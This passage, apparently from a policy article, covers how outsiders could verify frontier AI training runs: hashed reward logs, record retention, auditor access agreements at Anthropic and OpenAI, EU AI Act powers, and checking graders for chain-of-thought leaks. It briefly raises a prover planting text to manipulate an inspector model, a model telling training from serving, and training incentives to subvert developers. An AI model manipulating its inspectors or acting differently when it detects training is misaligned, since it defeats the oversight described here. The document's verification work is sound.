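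Reliability is a bigger worry. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The investigators could go back to the transcripts, but when a confidential inspector gives a wrong answer, nobody on the verifier's side can read the files and correct it. The prover also writes the files, so it could include text that manipulates the model reading them.

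The verifier could measure the inspector's error rate by adding environments with known faults and counting how many it misses. Having models from several developers read the same files would also help, though they might miss the same faults. Among the demonstrations Cankaya describes, the one closest to an inspector had a version of Claude use power, memory and temperature readings to distinguish training from serving. Judging what a grader rewards is a different and probably harder task.

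### Who keeps the records, and for how long

In these schemes the prover keeps the records and the verifier keeps only the hashes, so a theft from the verifier would reveal almost nothing. For the illustrative run, the verifier could store one 32-byte root for each update's part of the reward log, or 320 kilobytes in total. The prover would hold everything else, including up to 3.2 petabytes of weights and optimizer states.

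The division works only if a missing record counts as a failed check. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 updates are false and the verifier requests 300 at random. The sample will include about three false updates, with about a 95 percent chance of at least one. If the prover could blame missing records on a broken disk without penalty, it would hand over the accurate records and claim the false ones were lost. The verifier could then never prove a violation, however many records it requested.

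Cankaya therefore has the prover fail outright if it can't produce data that match a hash, whereas a failed replay only starts an investigation. The prover may regenerate the data instead of storing them, provided the hash comes out the same.

The rule can penalize an honest developer for poor storage. If the developer loses one episode in 100,000, a sample of 3,200 has about a 3 percent chance of including a lost one. With a second copy that fails independently, the chance falls to about one in three million. Hard drives are cheap enough to make a second copy reasonable. At the price Cankaya and colleagues assumed for storing network traffic, 3.2 petabytes would cost about €57,000.

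The retention period should be long. If the verifier can examine old records with newer software, a prover who cheats today has to defeat tools that don't exist yet. Later models may also inherit behavior from an earlier one, so a verifier may need the earlier model's records for as long as the later models are in use. Ordinary rules on computer logs are much less demanding. A US government memo, withdrawn in May 2026, told federal civilian agencies to keep full recordings of network traffic for 72 hours, and only at the highest of its four levels.

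In September 2026, OpenAI recommended keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as write-once accounts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would stop an agent or a careless employee from changing a transcript. OpenAI would still decide what to store and when to delete it, so an outside verifier would also need the transcripts' hashes.

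### What an auditor can demand in December 2026

Outside evaluators can see much more than they could a year ago, mostly because developers have voluntarily given them access. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic has come closer to its pledge. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticize these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs approval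 before it publishes.

Anthropic has kept customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture off limits. METR may be able to read environments and reward logs. But checking them by repeating a weight update requires the architecture, so METR would have to run Anthropic's code without seeing all of it.

Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

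OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which offer checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems according to what each assessment needs. Two of the four assessments are relevant to rewards:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
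- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints, episodes and monitoring records from that run.

Of the others, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

These terms give assessors access to more than documents and finished models, but less access than an employee has. Assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Limiting interviews weakens an audit, since Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs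 to be effective at verifying a wide range of claims.

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six technology companies signed the accord in September. It provides for independent assessment of safety controls but is voluntary, so an auditor gets a company's reward log only if the company agrees.

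The same is true of a developer's internal safety reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review at each stage of a model's development, overseen by the company's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. However, OpenAI also writes in the post that it now believes frontier training should have no live internet access. This change would help a verifier by removing one of the main obstacles to replaying an environment.

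State laws offer little immediate help. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so an auditor could examine a run from December 2026 only if the developer had kept the records. California passed a law on AI auditors in 2026, which would ordinarily take effect in January 2027. How much either law helps will depend largely on what auditors may examine. An audit of whether a company follows its published safety policy could rely entirely on documents and interviews, without any examination of the graders used in training.

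California's transparency law already requires such documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under that law and the EU's AI Act. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

The European Commission has the strongest standing powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document how they trained a model, what they designed it to optimize and how much computing power they used. Under Article 91, the Commission can request any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts. It can fine a company that supplies misleading information.

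These powers could cover environments, graders and reward logs, but only the Commission can use them, and only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Act doesn't require developers to submit hashes during training, so the Commission could receive a log without knowing whether the developer had rewritten it beforehand.

| Basis for access | Environments and graders | Reward logs | Compute records |
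|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Probably, through internal systems | Probably | Unclear |
| OpenAI's November agreements | Source code and training data, as each assessment requires | METR can sample episodes from one run | Absent from the published list |
| White House accord | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
| Illinois and California audit laws | No audits in Illinois before 2028; California's law probably not yet in force | Same | Same |
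| EU AI Act | On the Commission's request | On request, if needed to assess compliance | Total training compute, with more on request |

Investigators may be able to obtain more records than auditors. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI developers, and California sued OpenAI in November. Both can use legal powers to seek internal records, but they do so to establish whether a company broke the law, not to check an entire training run.

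### Testing OpenAI's rule on graders

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had already found that some of its graders had accidentally seen this reasoning, so there is good reason to check whether its software follows the guideline.

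A guideline doesn't establish what happened in any particular run. To test it, an outsider needs a factual claim, such as "no automated grader received the chain of thought during this run". Confirming that would take the following records:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| A definition of "chain of thought", and a list of what each grader may read | What exactly OpenAI is claiming |
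| The manifest, including the code that removes reasoning from transcripts | Which graders OpenAI declared and how it meant to hide the reasoning from them |
| Complete episodes, with the reasoning marked | Which text the graders should not have received |
| The exact input to every grader | What they did receive |
| Logs from the machines that ran the grading models | Whether any grading is missing from the reward log |
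| Rewards, batches, checkpoints and optimizer states | Whether the logged scores, and no others, produced the updates |
| Scheduler and power records | Whether there was other, undeclared reinforcement learning |

A verifier with the episodes and grader inputs could check every episode for copied reasoning instead of a sample. A program would look for passages that appear in both the reasoning and the grader's input but not in the task or the answer. The illustrative run's episodes come to about 400 gigabytes. A processor that handled only 10 megabytes a second would finish in about 11 hours, or about 22 if the grader inputs were just as large. The program could run in a sealed room and release only the number of matches.

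It would find even a leak that affected one episode in 100,000, which a random sample would probably miss. It would not recognize a paraphrase, for instance if another model had summarized the reasoning for the grader. To rule that out, someone would also have to read the code that prepares the grader's inputs.

METR's agreement gives it episodes and checkpoints from OpenAI's largest run, but the published terms don't mention grader inputs. Redwood Research had even less material when it reviewed OpenAI's written analysis of the earlier leaks. If OpenAI also gave METR the grader inputs and grading code, METR could look for leaks in that run. To confirm that the list of inputs was complete, METR would also need the logs from the grading machines and the compute records.
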